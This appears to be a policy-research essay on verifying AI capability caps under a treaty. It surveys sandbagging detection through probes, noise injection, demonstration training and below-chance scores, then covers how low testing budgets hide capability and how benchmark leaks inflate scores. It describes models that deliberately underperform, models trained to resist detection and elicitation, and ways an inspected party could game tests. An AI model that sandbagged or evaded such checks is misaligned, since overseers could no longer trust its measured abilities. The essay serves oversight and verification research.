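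Research from 2026 suggests that the inspectors' caution was justified. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on models that had learned to lie through training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a detector based on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the deception. An inspector can remove a prompt, so the results on trained models are the better guide to what inspectors would face under a treaty.

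Probes can also mistake ordinary changes to a model for deceit. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that probes flagged 99% of examples from honest models that had only received further training. They also found that a detector's success against a fixed case did not carry over to a party that adapted to the detector.

Other researchers have tried reading more of the model's internals. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that attention heads, small components that pass information between words, work together in consistently different ways under honest and sandbagging conditions. This might give inspectors a better signal than a single formula does, but a consistent difference in an experiment is not enough to judge whether an unfamiliar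 model is sandbagging.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried another method on the game's sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. They took several hundred variants of one base model, each trained to have a known habit, and used them to train a single add-on that makes such variants describe their own habits when asked. With the add-on attached, 33.0% of responses from Cedar and Oak contained claims of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from similar models that were not sandbagging.

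That is more than the earlier methods had found, but it is still a weak signal. If an inspector thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of sandbagging, one such confession would raise that estimate to about 19%. Asking many times would help only if the inspector knew how often honest models of that type confess. The add-on also never described what Cedar and Oak were doing. To build one for a treaty inspection, the inspector would have to train hundreds of variants of the inspected party's model.

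### Shaking the model

Noise injection tests for sandbagging by damaging a model at random. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025) reasons that this damage should worsen the performance of a model that is not sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the tendency to fail before it destroys the underlying skill. The method requires neither sample answers nor a theory of how deception appears inside a model.

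The tester adds a small random amount to each of the numbers that make up the model, runs the test, and repeats this with slightly more noise each time, through about a hundred levels. The tester does this whole sweep five times, with fresh random numbers each time. The improvement ratio is the best score with noise divided by the score without noise. A ratio near 1 is normal, and a much higher one suggests hidden ability.

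On school science questions, Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 1.03 when it was trying and 1.97 when a prompt told it to fail. For one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the ratio went from 1.03 to 10.3. The gap was much smaller in some other cases, such as the WMDP questions about weapons, where Llama's ratios were 1.07 and 1.18. A simple classifier that used only the ratios was correct 96.2% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

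In the most striking case, Mistral Large was not told to fail but was given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

Noise had far less effect on Cedar and Oak when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not, compared with about 2 for models that were merely following a prompt. Cedar's scores often rose under noise even with the password in place. Picking the best of many noisy runs also pushes the ratio above 1 for almost any model, so an inspector could not base an accusation on differences this small. The method also takes a lot of computing, because the inspector has to rerun the test at each level of noise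 and even one run of a long hacking exercise is demanding.

Adding noise to a model has worked better in other experiments. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist one method of drawing out hidden abilities, and noise exposed them. A large jump in performance under noise is therefore good evidence of hidden ability, but the absence of a jump is only weak evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

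### Training on a correct answer

The inspectors' best method was to train the model on a demonstration of the task. For each test, they took one transcript of Anthropic's Claude Opus solving a problem that the model had struggled with, trained the model on it many times, and kept the version that scored highest on the test.

This restored Cedar's full ability and raised its score above the one it reached with its password. The method would also have exposed Oak, but the inspectors ran out of time before they could apply it to the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 from the password.

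One example cannot teach a model much chemistry or programming, so if training on one example produces a large gain, most of it has to come from ability the model already had. Password-locking probably leaves that ability nearly intact and adds a habit of answering like a weaker model whenever the password is missing. Training on a good answer without the password contradicts that habit, and a little of this training is enough to switch it off. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had already found that a small number of good demonstrations often recovers a locked ability, even if they come from a narrow range of tasks.

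Honest models improved too, because their ordinary answers also leave some ability unused. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, which is why the inspectors kept accusing it of sandbagging. The small Llama gained ten points on part of the reasoning test after training on one programming example, exactly as much as it gained from a reasoning example. It can't have learned the puzzle answers from a piece of code, so it more likely learned a better way of setting out its work. Keeping the highest-scoring version will also have inflated every model's score a little.

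On tic-tac-toe, the demonstration gave away the answer. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win or draw every time by copying the moves it had seen, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. An inspector who wants to bring out a model's existing ability without teaching it the answers has to choose tests where the solution to one problem does not solve the others.

The demonstrations must also match the ability being tested. Training Cedar on a science example raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar was underperforming on both. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. A party that hid only the abilities named in the treaty would have a model like Oak, so an inspector would need demonstrations of those abilities, some of which nobody should write down and pass between governments. For open-ended work such as research,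 there may be no correct answer to demonstrate. Other kinds of training did not solve the problem. No model improved when the inspectors trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, although this had restored the performance of sandbagging models in earlier studies.

Reinforcement learning can help when examples are scarce. The tester rewards the model's own good attempts, so the tester only needs to be able to recognise success. But if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. Jang and colleagues showed that models can learn to resist reinforcement learning in this way, although training on correct demonstrations quickly restored the hidden abilities.

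The evidence favours training on demonstrations wherever an inspector can get them. But all of it comes from models that researchers had deliberately locked, usually with a modest amount of extra training. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags on its own, which might do well on the examples it trains on and still fail elsewhere. Both sandbagging models in the auditing game also came from the same Llama model. The method requires permission to train the inspected model, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers do not always get it.

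### Scores worse than guessing

To catch people who feign brain injury, psychologists use a memory test on which someone who remembered nothing would still get a predictable number of answers right by guessing. They treat a score far below that number as a sign of faking, because a person would need to know the right answers to avoid so many of them.

A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right on average. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around that average, is the square root of 100 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 4.3. A score of 12 is therefore three standard deviations below chance, and guessing would produce a score of 12 or less only about once in a thousand tests. If an inspector treated such scores as evidence of sandbagging and ran 50 tests on models that were only guessing, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be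 about 5%, so inspectors who run many tests should set a stricter threshold.

Below-chance scores are unusually suitable as evidence in a dispute between governments, because anyone can check the arithmetic without access to the inside of the model. But they expose only clumsy cheating, since a party that aims for a believable score passes. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking.

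Cacioli tried the test on three small models, each with fewer than nine billion parameters. He prompted them to underperform deliberately on ten-option multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, with 500 questions per subject. Random guessing would score about 10%. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama 3 8B obeyed it by favouring the letters E and F, which is an easy way to do badly without working out the right answer. When Cacioli instead asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics dropped to 2.4%. So at least some small models can avoid right answers, but telling them to underperform doesn't make them do so.

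In a second study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options to rule out an effect of how the questions were written. When prompted to underperform, Llama still chose E about half the time, although E now stood for different answers. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% when it was not prompted to underperform.

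An inspector could easily look for this pattern by shuffling the answer options and counting how often the model picks each letter. The check is worth doing, but the evidence for it comes from one small model following one blunt prompt, and nobody has measured how often honest models under pressure show the same pattern. Counting letters probably would not catch a model like Cedar, which had learned to copy how a real weak model answers.

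### Removing underperformance and proving intent

The inspectors in the game had to say which models were sandbagging. Checking a capability cap is easier, because the inspector only has to determine whether the model can do more than the treaty allows. If a model solves 12% of the hacking tasks when first tested and 60% after training on one demonstration, it is over a 20% limit, and the inspector doesn't need to explain the first score. The inspected party could object that the inspector had taught the model the skill, but it would have to explain how one demonstration raised the score so much. It could also repeat the training on its own copy of the model. This makes the result much better evidence than a probe reading, which the other side would have to take largely on trust.

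To enforce the limit itself, then, inspectors need to undo underperformance more than they need to prove it. The treaty would have to apply the limit to a model's score after a fixed amount of training on agreed examples, so that nobody had to interpret the gain. An honest model might rise from 12% to 22% after training, much as Baobab's science score rose by ten points, and treating that gain as a sign of cheating would implicate a compliant state. Each state could run the same training and test at home before the inspectors came, and keep its models far enough below the limit to be safe.

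An inspector trying to remove deliberate underperformance still cannot be sure when to stop, because a test sets no upper bound on ability. Taylor and colleagues knew they had recovered everything Cedar was hiding only because they had the password. Without it, an inspector can conclude only that a model that still scores 12% after training on good demonstrations is more likely to be weak than one that scores 12% without that training.

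Proof of intent matters when one government wants to punish another, or when a developer wants to know whether its own model can be trusted. The AI Security Institute cites the second reason for continuing to work on detection, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. But examining a model may not reveal an intention to underperform, because the only intention may have been the developer's. Taylor and colleagues doubt that Cedar and Oak had any conception of themselves as sandbagging, because training may have given them little more than a reflex. Cooney and colleagues found the same problem across seven families of models that researchers use to study deception, with little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

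A sudden jump in score after one demonstration does not prove that the developer meant the model to underperform. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer can create a sandbagging model by accident, through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge that hides it instead. A state trying to comply with a capability cap might do this. Its model would score low, recover quickly under training, and look the same to an inspector as a model the state had locked on purpose.

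## How low effort by testers hides capability

A state can pass an inspection without a password-locked model by handing over its best model, describing it honestly, and agreeing to a test that ends before the model has shown what it can do. Training on a demonstration exposed an ability that someone had hidden in Cedar and Oak, but in this case the score is low because the testers did too little.

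### Capability as a function of the test's budget

A model's score depends on the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the computing power allowed for each task, the number of attempts, and any further training the testers do. We call these together the budget, b, and write C(m, b) for the score of model m at that budget. A treaty that forbids any model with a C above 20% does not set a definite limit unless it also specifies b.

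The elicitation gap is the score at the best feasible budget minus the score at the budget the testers used. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100%, a gap of 95 points. Most gaps are harder to measure, because a score below 100% might still rise with a better budget. The feasible budget also depends on who is paying. A criminal group might spend a few thousand dollars on a task, while a government might spend millions, and a treaty has to account for the government's budget.

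Computing power per task is the easiest part of the budget to measure. Testers count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave models far more tokens than usual and recorded when each attempt first reached a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded within that budget. An inspector can therefore calculate the scores at all smaller budgets from one set of long runs, provided the model would not have worked differently under a tighter limit.

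The scaffold is harder to quantify. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared several scaffolds on two models and found that each scaffold failed in its own way, whichever model it was running. One tended to stall in idle loops until time ran out. Most of the differences between scaffolds were too small to distinguish from chance, but the paper still argues that a model's name alone doesn't fully describe what was tested.

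The time allowed for a test would still affect the result if a treaty compared models with people, for example by banning any model that outdoes human experts at AI research. *RE-Bench*, an older benchmark of seven research engineering tasks, found that the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The humans were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. A state accused of breaking such a ban would therefore ask for the longest test it could get, whereas under an ordinary cap it would want the shortest.

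In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, still considered this a good description of AI agents (METR 2026). It proposes measuring an agent's ability by the budget above which spending on humans gives better results than spending on the agent. That measure will stop working if agents begin to outperform humans at every budget.

### How repeated attempts add up

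Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. If testers allow only one attempt, the model looks almost harmless. If they allow 100, it has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once, because the chance that it fails every time is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. Now suppose a treaty forbids any model with more than a 50% chance of getting in. The model complies if testers allow 34 attempts, which give it a 49.7% chance, but is illegal if they allow 35, which give it a 50.7% chance.

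This calculation only matters if someone can recognise the successful attempt. An intruder usually can, because success gives them access to the network. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Letting models submit more answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Tests for a cap on hacking ability should therefore allow many attempts. The case for this is weaker for a cap on the ability to design biological weapons, since checking each design could take a laboratory weeks.

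An average score also doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. A model that solves 2 out of 100 tasks with one attempt at each might have a 2% chance on every task, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 87 of them. Or it might solve two easy tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case extra attempts would add nothing. Ten attempts per task would distinguish the two cases. Both would produce about 20 successes, but these would be spread over about 18 tasks in the first case and limited to the same two tasks in the second. An inspector could then estimate the result of 100 attempts without running them.

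### Gaps that testers have measured

In October 2026 the company Induction Labs published FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 long machine learning research tasks in which an AI agent gets a budget to spend on computing power and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got a score of 45.4 on a $10 budget, and that its score rose to 52.4 when the budget was $50 and to 58.8 when it was $200. If a treaty capped scores at 50, the model would have passed with $10 but failed with $50 or $200, and a government could spend many thousands of times more. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, gained much less, going from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200.

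The gaps in hacking tests are larger. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increases this estimate for the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a treaty banned models whose estimate exceeded a working day, the legality of these models would depend on the token limit testers chose. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set that spring took an expert 12 hours.

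A tight token limit affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. AISI finds that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The tasks that a tight limit cuts off are therefore likely to be the ones that matter for a treaty.

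On tasks other than hacking, the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The table shows how many points the models gained on average when the budget rose from the top of its usual range, and how many they gained between their first answer and their best. The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

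| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens per attempt | Gain from more tokens | Gain from more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
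| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains from extra tokens varied widely between models. The small gains in software partly reflect a high starting point, because testers already allow millions of tokens on those benchmarks. Between 1 million and 10 million tokens, AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because a model cannot check medical advice by running it, as it can with code.

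AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security firm Irregular and published in March 2026, found that low token limits hide hacking ability. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit hides more of each new generation's ability.

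METR's comparisons are the best evidence that testers can avoid hiding much capability without using a developer's own tools. In February 2026, METR compared its simple general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, to check whether its scaffolds were holding models back (METR 2026). Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better on METR's software tasks. METR's researcher suggests one reason is that the commercial scaffolds are designed for a human user to check in on the work. Quadrupling the token limit for Claude Opus 4.5, from 8 million to 32 million, also barely changed the result. So a competent tester with a generous budget can get close to what a developer's own scaffold achieves, at least on that kind of task with models of that time.

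An earlier experiment by METR (2024) had similar results. On 195 fairly easy tasks, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded 30%. METR raised the second figure to 38% by working on prompts, tools and a system for choosing between possible actions, but this gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much further once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

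The idea of measuring such gains systematically goes back to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper surveyed published techniques, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and estimated how much training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much training computation, and some to more than twenty times. The paper included no new experiments and compared results from different tasks. The later work measures the same model at several budgets, which is closer to what an inspector needs. It shows that the gap can be nearly zero on one benchmark and decisive on another.

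### Why weak testing suits a state that wants to comply on paper

Hiding capability with a short test leaves less evidence than password-locking, which requires someone to train a behaviour into the model that an inspector may find. The short test leaves no trace in the model's files. Probes for deception would find nothing because the model was working normally, and no engineer has to lie. A whistleblower could show only that colleagues had chosen a modest testing budget.

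A low token limit is easy to defend because reputable testers use one too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-running comparison. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but it keeps the limit so that results stay comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for the measure to work. A state could copy this published method exactly, report its score truthfully, and pass a model that would exceed a treaty's capability threshold at 50 million tokens.

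An evasive government could also use limited resources to excuse weak elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading AI developers, treats proper elicitation as part of what makes a test valid, but it also accepts that limited resources influence how developers test. That is reasonable for a company, but a government could cite it to defend inadequate testing.

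Even the choice of a well-known scaffold can lower a score. METR ran GPT-4 in two popular open-source packages, AutoGPT and an agent based on LangChain, and it did noticeably worse in both than in METR's own most basic agent. METR only wanted a comparison for its agents, but an inspected party could pick a package like these to lower its score, and the test record would look the same.

An inspector might expose a low test budget by looking at how the state itself uses the model. If the state's staff give the model 500 million tokens for a difficult task, a test with 2.5 million doesn't measure what the model does for them. A treaty could require the test budget to match the largest budget the state has ever used. But that would catch only states that had already used the model heavily, and a state could wait to do so until the inspectors had left.

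### A minimum effort standard

The treaty could prescribe the budget for each test, meaning the number of tokens and attempts, the tools, and the amount of further training. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish scores across a range of budgets, along with the full rules of the test, and a treaty could make that compulsory. Two governments could then at least base their arguments on the same curve of score against budget.

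The computing cost is modest. AISI's hacking runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the average price, 100 attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks would cost about $71,000. At the same rate, a task that takes a billion tokens would cost around $200 an attempt, so 100 attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $2 million. A government with a treaty at stake could afford that, though a company might object.

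Deciding how large a budget the standard should require is much harder. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until a model stops reaching harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar test for whether a curve has flattened. They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to get the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, the rate is about 10 points. They call the remaining growth weak when the rate is below 1 point.

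On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, and on TerminalBench all six were above it at 10 million, so an inspector following this rule would have had to keep testing in both cases. The limits of older models' capabilities were easier to find. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which asks whether extra computation after training undermines compute caps, found that scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period it examined.

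*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation for the change. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improved with more tokens only up to about the length of reasoning they had practised in training. Some recent models keep improving well past that point, though perhaps only in subjects such as mathematics and hacking, where progress is easy to recognise. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and thinks it makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. Outsiders rarely know how much computation a developer used per task in training, so they cannot tell how far beyond that amount they are testing.

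A written standard would also become outdated. In 2024 METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, which it considered generous, and its agents' scores had flattened by that point. A treaty that adopted that figure would now stop hacking tests too early, since AISI still sees gains at 100 times that budget. The best way to use the tokens also changes with the task and the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse when testers split the budget this way. Any fixed rule will suit some task or model poorly, so the treaty would need a technical committee with power to revise the standard, and each government would have a veto over revisions or want one.

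### Elicitation by the inspector

Inspectors could instead draw out the model's capabilities themselves, so that the inspected party no longer controls how much effort goes into the test. They would need skilled staff, their own scaffolds, and permission to train the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the special access that helps evaluators also makes it critical to prevent theft of the model's files. A state would be especially reluctant to give those files to a rival government's inspectors.

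Outside testers still depend on the developer for much of their information. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and about the model's expected capabilities. METR had little reason to suspect OpenAI of hiding a stronger result, but a treaty inspector could not trust a rival in the same way.

METR improved GPT-4 only a little beyond what OpenAI's own training had achieved, so inspectors who get a finished model and a large budget probably won't miss much of what the developer could get out of it at the time. But a state might present a raw model and do the further training later. The inspectors would then have to do in weeks the work that took GPT-4 from 5% to 30%. METR spent only a day or two trying to improve the raw version of GPT-4 with example prompts, and it says better results were probably possible.

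An inspector who trains a model to bring out its abilities may still underestimate it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, notes that a model might do better by following a strategy no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. In that case, training on demonstrations would not bring out its best performance. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". An inspector's confidence therefore has to rest on experience with similar models, which is awkward for a treaty.

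### A safety margin below the cap

If nobody can find the best feasible score, the inspector can require the measured score to stay below the limit by a wide margin. METR suggested a way to size this margin in a guide for evaluators. Evaluators measure how much their own improvements raise scores on a separate set of tasks, and use that to roughly estimate how a model would perform after more work.

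AISI's figures suggest how large the margin might have to be. In its hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the cap were 50% and the inspector measured 30%, the model would reach the cap after 3.7 more doublings, at about 650 million tokens, or around $130 an attempt at AISI's prices. To allow for a state that spends 100 times as much as the inspector, the margin would have to be about 36 points, so only models scoring below 14% would pass. A margin of five points would clearly be too small here, although scores can't keep rising at this rate forever and a different task would give a different slope.

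With this margin, honest states would have to give up every model scoring between 14% and 50%, even though the treaty was supposed to allow those models, and some would conclude that the real cap was 14%. Low thresholds also put the cutoff near the bottom of the scale, where a few lucky successes can decide the inspector's verdict.

Margins are also reliable only if future gains resemble past ones. Barnett and Thiergart think the similar buffers in AI companies' safety policies are poorly supported, partly because a better elicitation method could reveal the early warning signs and the dangerous ability at the same time. The new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo added 66 points in a single attempt, more than any margin under a 50% cap could have covered.

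### Why a certificate expires

Once the new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo appeared, any certificate based on the original test would have been worthless, even though the model had not changed and the inspector had applied the methods of the time correctly.

Several ordinary developments can also raise a model's score after it has been certified. AISI notes that as the price of tokens falls, abilities that were once too expensive to use become affordable. In the worked example above, if the number of tokens a dollar buys doubled every year, a model certified at 30% would reach the 50% cap in under four years on the same budget. New tools can also supply abilities the model lacks. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills for a task may learn the rest from material in its prompt, so even a newly published manual could raise its score. Further training changes the model's files,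 but Davidson and colleagues found that it typically costs less than 1% of the original training, so a state could do it quickly and without using enough computing power to attract notice.

A certificate should therefore state the exact model files the inspector tested, the testing budget, and an expiry date. The files matter because developers keep training a model under the same name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A certificate might last a year or less for a model close to the cap, and longer for a weak one. Inspectors could also reopen a case whenever somebody published a much better scaffold, which would take fairly little work if they kept the old tests ready to run.

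The treaty would still have to specify what happens when a certified model fails its second test. Its owner may have spent two years building it into hospitals and power companies in good faith. If the developer has published the files, copies will be on computers worldwide and no government can recall them. The state would breach the cap because someone else, possibly in a rival country, had written better software.

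## How leaked questions and cheating distort scores

Leaked questions and cheating usually make a model look more capable than it is, whereas sandbagging and weak elicitation make it look less capable. Inflated scores matter under a capability cap because a high score suggests that a government has broken the treaty. That government will ask whether its model really solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

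### How test questions reach a model

Developers train models on text from much of the public internet, so a test posted there will probably enter a later model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several routes. Web scrapers collect the test files, along with blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. Questions similar to those on the test end up in the examples developers use for further training, and some developers add test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

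*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that tests with restricted access can still leak when someone bundles data from many sources, or through distillation (training one model on another's output).

An inspection can also cause a leak. If the model runs on the inspected party's computers, every question passes through them, and the developer can keep a copy. An inspector who reuses the questions a year later should assume that the developer has read them.

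### Ways to measure contamination

The most direct way to detect leaked questions is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. This requires access to the data, which developers guard closely, and it misses reworded or translated questions.

Researchers without that access can write new questions that match the old ones and compare the scores. An early example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public collection of school maths problems, with their scores on a new set called GSM1k. Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, scored 43.7% on the old questions and 35.7% on the new ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

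Dated questions work in a similar way. Some benchmarks keep adding problems as people publish them, so a tester can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ended. A much lower score on the newer problems suggests that the older ones leaked. It could also mean that the newer problems are harder, and a government could lie about when the model's training data ended.

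Sometimes a model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often went on to write out the rest of the test in order. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, together with their official solutions, and in one case it kept the original's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

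If a model recites test questions word for word when the text was not in its input, that is strong evidence of a leak. A lack of recitation is much weaker evidence that there was no leak, since a model can benefit from leaked questions it never recites.

### How much of a score comes from the leak

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates each model's scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average falls by only 1.5 points.

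The 16.6-point fall does not measure how much ERNIE gained from the leak. Its HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, or 6 problems out of 164, but only 6 problems had not leaked, and ERNIE solved all of them. On GSM8k, the same figures imply that it solved about 92% of the questions it recited and 86% of the others. The true effect may be bigger than that gap, because the strict matching rule probably missed some leaks. Even so, ERNIE could evidently solve most of these old and fairly easy problems without reciting the answers.

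*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of a leak directly. Singh made 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task. He then trained two versions of each model and gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Any difference between the two versions on the same task had to come from the leak. Across two models and two programming languages, leaked answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

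Rewording the leaked questions barely reduced the gain from having seen them. When Singh also changed the names and structure of the data, the models still gained between 2.8 and 5.6 points. An inspector therefore can't fix a leaked test by paraphrasing it. Inspectors also can't subtract a standard amount from the scores, because the size of the effect depended on both the model and the type of task.

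Testers can also change a task's requirements and see whether the model adapts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated such a test on 89 programming tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the fall could be because the changed tasks were harder. The researchers also asked the model to list its instructions on 66 other tasks. On 34 of them, the list appeared to include rules that existed only in the hidden marking program, compared with 6 for the model's predecessor. An AI judge counted these matches, and some could be informed guesses. For example, the model listed the ranges of the four voices in a choir, which it might have learned from a harmony textbook.

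### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a report of a bug in a real open-source program and must fix it. Hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Its scores became a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

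The bugs and their fixes were public before anyone built a test from them, so a model could learn the answers by training on the programs' code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. For one problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the identification number to do this.

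Faulty marking increased the leak's effect on scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One marking program required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail, while a model that remembered the original repair would pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the 6.0 points the best published score had gained in the previous six months.

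OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Leaks seemed rarer in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete repair. But human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. A government accused on the basis of such a test would have good reason to demand to see the questions.

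### What a leak does to a verdict

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that scores above 65% on a test. A state's model can solve 60% of questions it has never seen, so it would comply if none of the test had leaked. But if 30% of the questions have leaked into its training data, and it gets 95% of those right, its score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 95 = 70.5%, and the state appears to be in breach. A smaller leak could cause the same false alarm. The model is 35 percentage points more likely to answer a question correctly if it has leaked, so the score passes 65% once more than a seventh of the test has leaked.

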